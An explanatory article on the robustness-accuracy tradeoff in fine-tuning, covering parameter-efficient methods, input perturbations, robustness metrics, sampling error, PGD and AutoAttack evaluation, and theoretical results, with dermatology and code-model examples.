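# The robustness-accuracy tradeoff in fine-tuning models for specialised domains

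## Fine-tuning, input perturbations and the two goals

Fine-tuning takes a machine-learning model already trained on a large, general dataset and trains it further for a narrower task, such as reading medical scans or writing code. People who fine-tune a model usually want it to be accurate, meaning that it gives right answers on ordinary inputs, and robust, meaning that it still gives right answers when inputs are blurred, mistyped or deliberately tampered with. A robustness-accuracy tradeoff occurs when a training decision improves one and worsens the other.

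Skin lesions are a convenient example. Dermatologists photograph moles and other marks through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining the skin. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) presents 10,015 of these photographs, each labelled with one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and the common benign mole, or nevus. Ten thousand images are far too few to train a large image model from scratch. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, reported only modest accuracy after training on 1.3 million images and good results with 14 million or more.

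The developer of a lesion classifier starts from a pretrained model, such as ViT-Base, the "Base" size of the Vision Transformer. ViT-Base cuts a picture into square patches (196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a picture 224 pixels wide and high) and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then process these lists in sequence. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which works on each patch separately. After the last block, a single list of 768 numbers represents the whole picture, and a final layer, the head, converts it into one score per category. Pretraining sets the model's weights, which are its roughly 86 million adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the model predicts the category of each of the 14 million labelled pictures in ImageNet-21k, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts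 every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

The pretrained head scores about 21,000 general categories and is useless for lesions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace it with a new layer of 768 × K weights, where K is the number of new classes. For seven diagnoses, the layer has 5,376 weights. They all start at zero, so every photograph initially gets the same seven scores. Training then resumes on the lesion photographs. Fine-tuning methods differ in what they do with the other 86 million weights.

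### What each method changes

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's pretrained weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the result in *LoRA* as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the pretrained weights and ΔΦ is the change to them. ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model, so a clinic with ten tasks has to store ten complete models.

Linear probing goes to the other extreme and trains only the new head. Because the rest of the network stays fixed, each training photograph needs to pass through it only once. In *ADAPT*, Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026) adapted general image models to dermatology and tested them both ways. For linear probing, they passed each image through the frozen network once and fitted a logistic regression to its outputs.

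Between the two lie the parameter-efficient methods, which train a small set of added or selected weights along with the new head. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, rests on a hypothesis of Hu and colleagues: the change that a task requires in a weight matrix has a simple structure, and the product of two thin matrices can capture it. The method freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and replaces it in the computation by

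W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, a small number, and the scaling constant α. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and training starts from exactly the pretrained model. An attention matrix in ViT-Base is 768 by 768, with 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 6,144 weights each, or 12,288 in total, which is one forty-eighth of the original number. Ranks this low are normal in the field; *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a search over ranks 4 and 8 on a dermatology dataset. After training, the developer can add the product into W₀, and the finished model runs as fast as before. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them.

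Adapters are new layers inserted between the existing matrices, which are left unchanged. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) describe an adapter that reduces a list of d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original list. The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first its output is almost the same as its input. It has 2md + d + m parameters. With d = 768 and m = 96, that is 148,320 parameters, and putting one adapter in each of twelve blocks adds about 1.8 million.

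Compacter, from Karimi Mahabadi, Henderson and Ruder (2021), in *Compacter*, keeps the shape of the adapter and builds its two matrices from much smaller pieces. It uses the Kronecker product A ⊗ B, which replaces every entry of a small matrix A by that entry times the whole of a matrix B. Each adapter matrix is a sum of n such products:

W = A₁ ⊗ (s₁t₁ᵀ) + … + Aₙ ⊗ (sₙtₙᵀ)

All adapters in the network share the n-by-n matrices A₁ to Aₙ, while each adapter has its own pairs of vectors s and t. The 768-by-96 matrix of the adapter above holds 73,728 numbers. With n = 4, Compacter builds it from 864 numbers in the vectors and 64 in the shared matrices.

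Two further methods add almost no parameters. A typical layer computes Wx + b, where the bias b is a list of constants that shifts the output. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) train only the biases and the head. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) proposes IA3, which uses trained factors to multiply the keys and values in each block's attention layer and the inner signals of its feed-forward network. The factors all start at one, so they initially change nothing. ViT-Base needs 768 + 768 + 3,072 = 4,608 factors per block.

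In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) applied all seven methods to ViT-Base. The methods train different shares of the model's weights, and the largest share is ten thousand times the smallest.

| Method | What training changes | Share of weights trained, in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 100% |
| Adapter | Inserted bottleneck layers | 2.03% |
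| LoRA | Two thin matrices beside each attention matrix | 1.19% |
| BitFit | Bias terms | 0.13% |
| Compacter | Inserted layers built from shared pieces | 0.07% |
| IA3 | Scaling factors on internal signals | 0.07% |
| Linear probing | The new head only | 0.01% |

IA3's 4,608 factors are a small share of the parameters, but they can still have a large effect because they act on every image patch that passes through the block.

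### Kinds of altered input

An attack on the lesion classifier starts from a photograph x and looks for a small change δ that leads to a wrong diagnosis. Somebody has to say what "small" means. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, do so by fixing a set of allowed perturbations in advance. For images they use a norm ball, the set of all pictures within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original. Their measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single value in the picture:

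B(x, ε) = { x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

Here i runs over all the colour values. A digital photograph commonly stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the scanned slides in HAM10000 use this 8-bit format. Software divides these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. With an ε of 4/255, the attacker can therefore change each original number by at most 4. A brownish pixel with red 180, green 120 and blue 105 could end up with red from 176 to 184, green from 116 to 124 and blue from 101 to 109. A change of 4 is 1.6% of the full range, and few people would notice it. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker can change each one separately in whichever direction does the most damage.

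Studies choose very different limits. Li and colleagues use 1/255, while the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten everyday classes, is 8/255, which *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises as unrealistically strong. A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so a given model's robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows, and a figure reported without its ε means little. Some studies instead measure distance with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the others barely change.

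Common corruptions can occur without an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents fifteen of them in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. Some, such as snow, are irrelevant to dermatoscopy, but a dermatoscope can easily produce defocus blur, odd brightness or compression artefacts. Tschandl and colleagues excluded photographs from HAM10000 that were out of focus or had gel bubbles over the lesion, though they kept those with hairs, so a clean test on this dataset leaves out some of the pictures that a busy clinic would produce.

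Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption tests, which measure average performance over changes that nobody tailored to the model, from adversarial tests, which measure worst-case performance over changes within a small limit. A result on one kind of test doesn't determine the result on the other. Robust accuracy at 4/255 is a lower bound on accuracy under any random noise that stays within that limit, but a blurred photograph usually lies far outside it.

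Researchers usually limit changes to text by counting edits or restricting their type, because text has no colour values to adjust slightly. Suppose a language model receives the question "Is a mole that has grown and changed colour dangerous?" A character-level change might turn "grown" into "grwon", a word-level change might replace it with "enlarged", and a sentence-level change might rephrase the whole question or add an irrelevant remark about the weather. Any of these can happen by accident, or can be an attack if someone searches for the version that makes the model fail. Changing one word can also change the right answer, which a four-step shift in colour hardly ever does. If "shrunk" replaces "grown", a different reply may be correct, in which case the test no longer measures robustness.

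Changing the prompt format does not change the question itself. The tester might label the answer options (A) and (B) instead of 1 and 2, reword the instruction, or reorder the worked examples that precede the question. Liu and colleagues note that wording and order can shift results considerably when a model works from examples in its prompt, so they report the median accuracy over many prompt templates.

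### Distribution shift

In every case so far, each altered input has a clean version with the same correct answer. Under distribution shift, the test data are unaltered but come from a different source. Sağlam and colleagues list the device, imaging method, body site and patient population as reasons lesions look different across collections. HAM10000 itself contains such a shift. Some of its images come from a referral centre in Vienna, whose high-risk patients often have many moles, and others from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, whose patients typically have severe sun damage. The two institutions used different instruments.

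A developer who trained a classifier on the Vienna photographs and tested it on the Queensland ones would probably find lower accuracy and have trouble explaining why. Nevi make up 76% of the Vienna images and 36% of the Queensland images, according to counts published by Tschandl and colleagues. A classifier that tends to predict "nevus" would lose accuracy in Queensland even if the instruments and the skin were identical. Blurring a test set avoids this problem because the patients and diagnoses stay the same.

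Researchers use "robustness" for all of these, though Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that many use it only for adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues test attacks and distribution shift separately. For distribution shift, they train on one style of picture, such as clip art, and test on others. Evidence about one kind of robustness is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

### When a choice is a tradeoff

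Take two versions of the lesion classifier that differ in one training choice, say LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Call their clean accuracies C₁ and C₂ and their perturbed accuracies P₁ and P₂. The choice is a tradeoff if one of the two scores rises and the other falls, that is, if

(C₂ − C₁) × (P₂ − P₁) < 0

A choice that raises both scores is simply better, and one that lowers both is simply worse.

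These cases are easy to confuse if we look only at the gap between a model's scores on clean and altered photographs. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first version scores 80% on clean photographs and 50% on altered ones, a gap of 30 points. A second version that scores 85% and 42% is a tradeoff. A version that scores 88% and 56% is better on both, although its gap has widened to 32 points. A version that scores 70% and 46% is worse on both, although its gap has narrowed to 24 points. Judged by the gap alone, the better model would seem less robust than the worse one.

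For attacks, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the norm ball includes the unaltered photograph and the attacker is free to change nothing. At the start of fine-tuning, when the head gives every lesion the same scores, both accuracies are poor, and robust accuracy cannot rise until clean accuracy does. Li and colleagues saw the two rise together early in training before robust accuracy began to fall. The same training run can therefore show a gain in both, or a gain in one and a loss in the other, depending on which saved stages of the model one compares. Anyone claiming a tradeoff has to name the two models or stages being compared, the kind of alteration and its limit.

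## How the tradeoff is measured

The simplest score for robustness is the accuracy drop, C − P, where C is clean accuracy and P is perturbed accuracy. A drop of five points hardly matters to a model that starts at 90%, but it costs a model that starts at 10% half of its right answers. Studies of code-writing models often divide the drop by clean accuracy, which gives the relative degradation:

RD = (C − P) / C = 1 − P/C

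An RD of 0% means that the alterations do not reduce the model's performance, and 100% means that it fails on every altered input. Both scores improve as the gap between C and P narrows, even when C and P are both low. For example, a lesion classifier that labels every photograph "nevus" has a drop and an RD of zero.

### Three code models

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) used relative degradation to judge language models that write Python programs. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions and, separately, on instructions with typing errors, changed words and rephrased sentences. One of their test sets, HumanEval, consists of short programming problems with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. Clean accuracy on HumanEval is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes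 all the tests. Perturbed accuracy is the same share after similar changes to the wording of the problems. These scores are not robust accuracies, because nobody searches for the wording that would make a particular model fail.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Accuracy drop | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | Clean | 21.3% | 17.9% | 3.4 points | 15.96% |
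| StarCoderBase-1B | Perturbed | 20.2% | 17.7% | 2.5 points | 12.38% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Clean | 35.4% | 25.4% | 10.0 points | 28.25% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Perturbed | 33.0% | 29.3% | 3.7 points | 11.21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Clean | 51.5% | 45.2% | 6.3 points | 12.23% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Perturbed | 50.0% | 42.4% | 7.6 points | 15.20% |

After training on perturbed data, StarCoderBase-1B solved fewer clean problems and fewer perturbed problems, yet its relative degradation (RD) improved by more than three and a half points. RD depends on the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy, so it falls when clean accuracy shrinks by a larger proportion than perturbed accuracy. Here clean accuracy lost 5.2% of its original value and perturbed accuracy lost 1.1%. If clean accuracy had stayed at 21.3%, RD would have risen to 16.9%, so the whole improvement came from the model failing more clean problems.

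CodeLlama-7B traded accuracy for robustness, losing 2.4 points on clean problems and gaining 3.9 on altered ones. If its clean accuracy had stayed at 35.4%, RD would still have fallen to 17.2%, so about 11 of the 17 points of improvement in RD come from better answers to altered problems and the rest from the lower clean score. DeepSeek-Coder got worse on every measure.

Judging by the last two columns alone, a reader would consider StarCoderBase-1B and CodeLlama-7B the same kind of success. A study has to report both clean and perturbed accuracy for every model it compares, because readers can't recover these figures from the drop, though they can use them to compute it.

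Relative degradation can also be negative. CodeGen-2B, another of the models, scored 13.8% on clean problems and 14.3% on altered ones after training on clean data, an RD of −3.62%. Liu and colleagues treat a negative value as a sign of weak robustness because they want a model's score to neither rise nor fall, but the half-point difference here is less than one programming problem.

### Sampling error

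HumanEval contains 164 problems, of which Liu and colleagues used 161, so each problem is worth 0.62 points. StarCoderBase-1B's score fell by the equivalent of fewer than two problems on the clean version and about a third of a problem on the altered version. A drop of a third of a problem is possible only if the scores are averages over several attempts or test sets.

The 161 problems are a sample of all the problems that the test's designers might have written, and another sample would give another score. If a model solves a share p of N problems, the standard error of its score is

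SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error is 3.2 points for p = 21.3% and N = 161, and 3.9 points for p near 50%. If we treat two scores as coming from separate samples, the errors of both contribute to the error of their difference. The difference between 21.3% and 20.2% therefore has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and a difference would have to reach about 9 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

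That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same problems. Models tend to find the same problems easy and the same ones hard, and this shared part cancels when we subtract one model's result from the other's on each problem:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis wherever practical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated its effect on HumanEval for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems. A difference must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 8 in a paired one. If each model also answers every problem many times and the evaluator averages the results, 2 to 4 points are enough.

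Differences of one or two points are no larger than the lowest of these limits. CodeLlama-7B's gain of 3.9 points and loss of 2.4 both fall within the range of 2 to 4. Two fine-tuned versions of one model probably agree on more problems than two unrelated models do, which would make smaller differences detectable, but only a paired analysis of the individual problems could confirm this. Without that analysis, the table is good evidence about how the metrics behave but weak evidence about these three models.

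Liu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found only minor variations, but every run used the same 161 test problems. Wang distinguishes the noise in a model's answers, which repetition can average out, from the noise in the choice of questions, which it cannot. Liu and colleagues also applied Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction. For training on mixed alterations, the result was p = 0.00085 across 24 pairs, but p = 0.16 for the six pairs from the mixed test set alone, one for each model. The 24 pairs reuse the same six models and the same problems, so they provide much less evidence than 24 independent results would. The tests also compare relative degradation, so even a sound result would not establish that the models solved more of the altered problems.

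Ten paraphrased versions of each of 161 problems make 1,610 test items, but these provide less evidence than 1,610 separate problems would, because a model that cannot solve a problem will probably fail all ten versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates its errors by resampling whole problems, each with all of its paraphrases.

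Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose can mislead even with a larger test set. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, asked 41 language models to identify the purpose of each of 500 requests to a voice assistant. They excluded models with clean accuracy of 30% or less from the discussion of robustness, because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typing errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% and lost 1.3 points, and Ganesh and colleagues recommend it for users who make many typing errors.

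Subtracting each drop from the clean accuracy gives a perturbed accuracy of 60.1% for the first model and 61.1% for the second. With 500 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two models are about equally good on mistyped requests. The first is over nine points better on clean ones, so it looks like the better choice for almost any user, even though its drop is nine times as large. Both drops were also measured with a single random set of typing errors.

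### Corruption error and severity

Image studies have to combine results for many corruptions at several strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich start from error rates (100% minus accuracy) and divide them by those of AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images. For one corruption c, such as fog, they add up the model's error rates E at the five levels of severity and compute

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

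The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over all fifteen corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7, so it makes about three quarters as many errors on corrupted pictures as AlexNet. SqueezeNet has a lower clean error than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%) but an mCE of 104.4, so replacing AlexNet with SqueezeNet improves accuracy on clean pictures but reduces robustness to corruption.

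mCE rewards high accuracy on corrupted pictures, whatever the reason for it. A model that is better at recognising everything will have a lower mCE even if corruptions cost it as many points as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE = [(E₁ − E_clean) + … + (E₅ − E_clean)] / (the same sum for AlexNet)

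They found negligible change in relative mCE between AlexNet and the ResNet networks, although mCE had fallen by about a quarter. The newer networks were more accurate on corrupted pictures mainly because they were more accurate in general. Relative mCE is a form of accuracy drop, and as with other such measures, a model can improve its score by doing worse on clean pictures.

The severity levels have no common unit. An ε of 4/255 means the same limit in any study that measures distance in the same way, but "level 3" is a setting of the program that draws the fog or blurs the picture. Level 3 fog may hide an object that level 3 brightness leaves visible. Dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's calibrates the scores, so that errors count for less under corruptions where AlexNet also makes many. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do. The calibration is for everyday objects,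 though, and a blur that barely affects the recognition of a dog may erase the fine pigment lines in a mole. Medical benchmarks that set their own severity bands therefore use different scales, so the same level number does not imply the same difficulty.

A program generates all of these corruptions, but developers need to know how a model handles real fog or a real out-of-focus lens. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares the two on street scenes, using models that were trained to label the parts of a scene on ordinary photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. Their average performance under synthetic corruptions at severity 3 correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in bad weather and at night.

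Other evidence is less favourable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites 2020 work on models trained from scratch, in which robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural shifts. It also cites 2021 work in which the correlation was much stronger with a broad range of corruptions. The correlation in the driving result may arise partly because generally better models tend to do better on both tests. A fine-tuning choice that narrows the gap on synthetic blur may therefore not narrow it on real blur. Synthetic tests are good for controlled comparisons, but a clinic would still need to test models on photographs from its own instruments.

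### Searching for the worst alteration

Robust accuracy is harder to measure because nobody can try every permitted alteration of a picture to find the worst one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it by changing the picture in steps that increase the model's loss. This requires access to the model's weights.

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the limit ε.
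2. Compute the loss for the correct diagnosis, and its gradient with respect to the picture. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that increases the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step η in that direction.
4. Return any value that has gone beyond ε to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong answer.

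In symbols, one round is

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ]

where xₖ is the picture after k rounds, y is the correct answer, L is the loss, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture and Π is the projection. Li and colleagues use ε = 1/255, η = 0.25/255 and 15 rounds. Four steps in the same direction take a colour value to its limit, and the remaining rounds allow the attack to change course.

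Measured robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which the attack fails. A picture is certainly vulnerable if PGD finds an alteration that fools the model, but if PGD finds none, a better search might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two main reasons why PGD fails. The first is its fixed step size. If this is poorly chosen, the search gets stuck and extra rounds help little. The second is its usual loss function, cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.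 Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by 1,000 would cause this without changing any of its answers. One CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 81.3% had a robust accuracy of 79.7% under an attack that used cross-entropy, but only 40.2% under a combination of four attacks.

That combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from attacks that fail in different circumstances:

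- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best picture so far.
- **APGD with a different loss** runs the same search on a ratio of differences between output scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick above has no effect.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
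- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

The second attack's loss is, in its basic form,

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct answer, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. A positive value means that the attack has succeeded.

AutoAttack counts an image as vulnerable if any of its four attacks succeeds, so the robust accuracy it reports can never be higher than the figure from its strongest attack alone. Its settings are fixed in advance, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published defended models. In 48 cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case it was 0.03 points higher.

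When robustness is measured with a weak attack, a model that trades robustness for accuracy can seem to improve both. Wang and Zhang reported 92.8% clean accuracy and 66.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 2019 defence. The reported figures for the older, adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues were 87.1% and 47.0%, so the newer model seemed better on both measures. Under the stronger AutoAttack, however, the newer model's robust accuracy was 26.9% and the older model's was 44.0%, which means the newer model was more accurate on clean data but less robust.

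AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the best known figure from any attack. For a few models, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. One classifier of handwritten digits has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures.

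Studies of fine-tuning use different attacks to measure robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* applies AutoAttack with three distance measures, while Li and colleagues rely on PGD, so their robust accuracies may be too high. Any such overestimate probably does not undermine their main finding, that robust accuracy falls late in training. Models usually become more confident as training continues, and high confidence weakens PGD, which would make the later stages look more robust than they are.

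### The Pareto frontier and the course of training

Robust accuracy can rise and then fall during fine-tuning, so testing only the finished model can miss the peak. Li and colleagues measured clean and robust accuracy every 50 training steps up to step 700, and less often after that. On Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 256 categories, robust accuracy in several methods rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. When two finished models are compared, one method may look more robust only because it learns more slowly and its robustness has not fallen as far.

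The Pareto frontier takes in the whole path. Plot every saved stage with robust accuracy on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical axis, then remove each stage that another one beats on both. To reduce the frontier to a single number, Li and colleagues extend its two end points to enclose an area and measure that area:

A = ∫ C(r) dr, from r = 0 to the highest robust accuracy reached

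C(r) is the height of the frontier at robust accuracy r. Suppose, hypothetically, that one run has four saved stages, with clean and robust accuracies of 70% and 25%, 80% and 18%, 85% and 20%, and 90% and 10%. The stage at 80% and 18% drops out, because the one at 85% and 20% beats it on both. If we join the other three with steps, the area is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.21

The last stage alone would have an area of 0.09. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the areas range from 0.02 to 0.34, depending on the method and the dataset.

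A method gets a large area by reaching good combinations of the two accuracies, even if only briefly during training. The area does not show where on the frontier those combinations lie. For example, a second hypothetical method with a single stage at 60% clean and 40% robust accuracy has an area of 0.24, more than the run above, but a clinic that needs at least 80% clean accuracy could not use it. The clinic should compare the methods' robust accuracies at 80% clean accuracy.

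The area also depends on how the researchers collected the points. Saving more stages can increase the area but never reduce it, so a fair comparison needs the same schedule for every method. A larger ε reduces the area by lowering robust accuracy. Sampling error biases the area upward, because a stage that scores well by luck is more likely to end up on the frontier. A developer who wants to use one of these intermediate stages should choose it on one set of photographs and measure its two accuracies on another.

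## Theory: when accuracy and robustness must conflict

An ideal lesion classifier would give the right diagnosis for every photograph and for every slightly altered copy of it. For some kinds of data, no such classifier can exist, however a model is fine-tuned. When one can exist, a tradeoff seen in an experiment must have another cause, such as the type of model, the training procedure or a shortage of data. Theorists have proved that both cases occur, mostly for artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly.

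### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known proof of a conflict. The proof uses data with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d + 1 numbers, or features. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is weak, following a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η (eta) is small.

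Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy if p = 0.95. A classifier with the highest clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is its mean for the other class. The accuracy of the averaging classifier falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. In a photograph of a mole, an irregular outline might be a robust feature and a faint regularity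 in the pixel values a non-robust one.

A cleverer combination of the two kinds of feature does not escape the problem. Call the class whose distribution the weak features follow the class that they point to. On clean inputs this is always the correct class, and after the attack it is always the wrong one. Let A be the probability that a classifier contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree, and B the probability that it sides with the strong feature when they disagree. Its clean error δ (which in this section no longer stands for a perturbation) is

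δ = pA + (1 − p)B

Under attack, the strong feature is right with probability p and disagrees with the weak ones, so the classifier is right only if it sides with the strong feature. With probability 1 − p both kinds point to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it contradicts both. Other attacks may do more damage, so

robust accuracy ≤ pB + (1 − p)A ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

The last step holds because p is at least one half. For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

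| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The strong feature is wrong for 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier that is 99% accurate has to follow the weak features in four fifths of these cases. The attack creates the same disagreement between the strong and weak features in the other 95% of inputs. The classifier cannot distinguish the two situations, so it follows the strong feature in only one fifth of the attacked cases, and one fifth of 95% gives the 19%.

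More data or a larger model would not help, because the bound applies to every classifier, including one that knows the distributions exactly. But the bound depends on the size of the attack. With ε = 0.02 instead of 0.06, the weak features still favour the correct label on average, and the averaging classifier keeps an accuracy of 84%.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier's position in the table depends on how it is trained. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training drops the weak features and gives p for both. Their experiments on real images followed this pattern only in part. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 86.5% and raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 57.8%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training with a limit of 0.1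 raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% and left clean accuracy at about 99.3%. The theorem proves that the conflict can be inherent in data, but doesn't show whether any particular image dataset has it.

### Errors near the decision boundary

A more general way to look at robust error starts from the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to another. An attack can succeed in two situations: the classifier was already wrong, or it was right but the input lies within ε of the boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

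robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one, which equals the drop in accuracy under attack. This equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a tradeoff, because a change in training could reduce both terms. Zhang and colleagues used it to design TRADES, a training loss with one term for each kind of error.

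They also give an example in which the two terms conflict. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. The example is rather artificial, since the attacker can move an input into a stripe where a different answer is correct. Changing the colours in a photograph by a few steps should not change its correct class.

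Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found a conflict that depends on how common each class is. In their basic model, the inputs of each class form a round normal cloud with variance 1 in every direction. The centres of the clouds lie at distance m on either side of a midpoint, and a share π of inputs belongs to the first class. The attacker can move an input by a distance of up to ε, measured with the ℓ2 norm. They proved that the best classifier only has to measure how far an input lies along the line between the two centres and answer "first class" beyond the threshold

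c = ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(m − ε))

This holds whenever ε is less than m. For equally common classes, the logarithm is zero and so is c, whatever the value of ε. The same classifier then has the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, and there is no tradeoff. If one class is rarer, the threshold moves towards its centre as ε grows, so no classifier can be best at both. One of their examples has m = 1, ε = 0.5 and a first class that makes up 20% of inputs. Working out the accuracies from the formula gives:

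| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of rare class recognised on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs (c = 0.69) | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Best under attack (c = 1.39) | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

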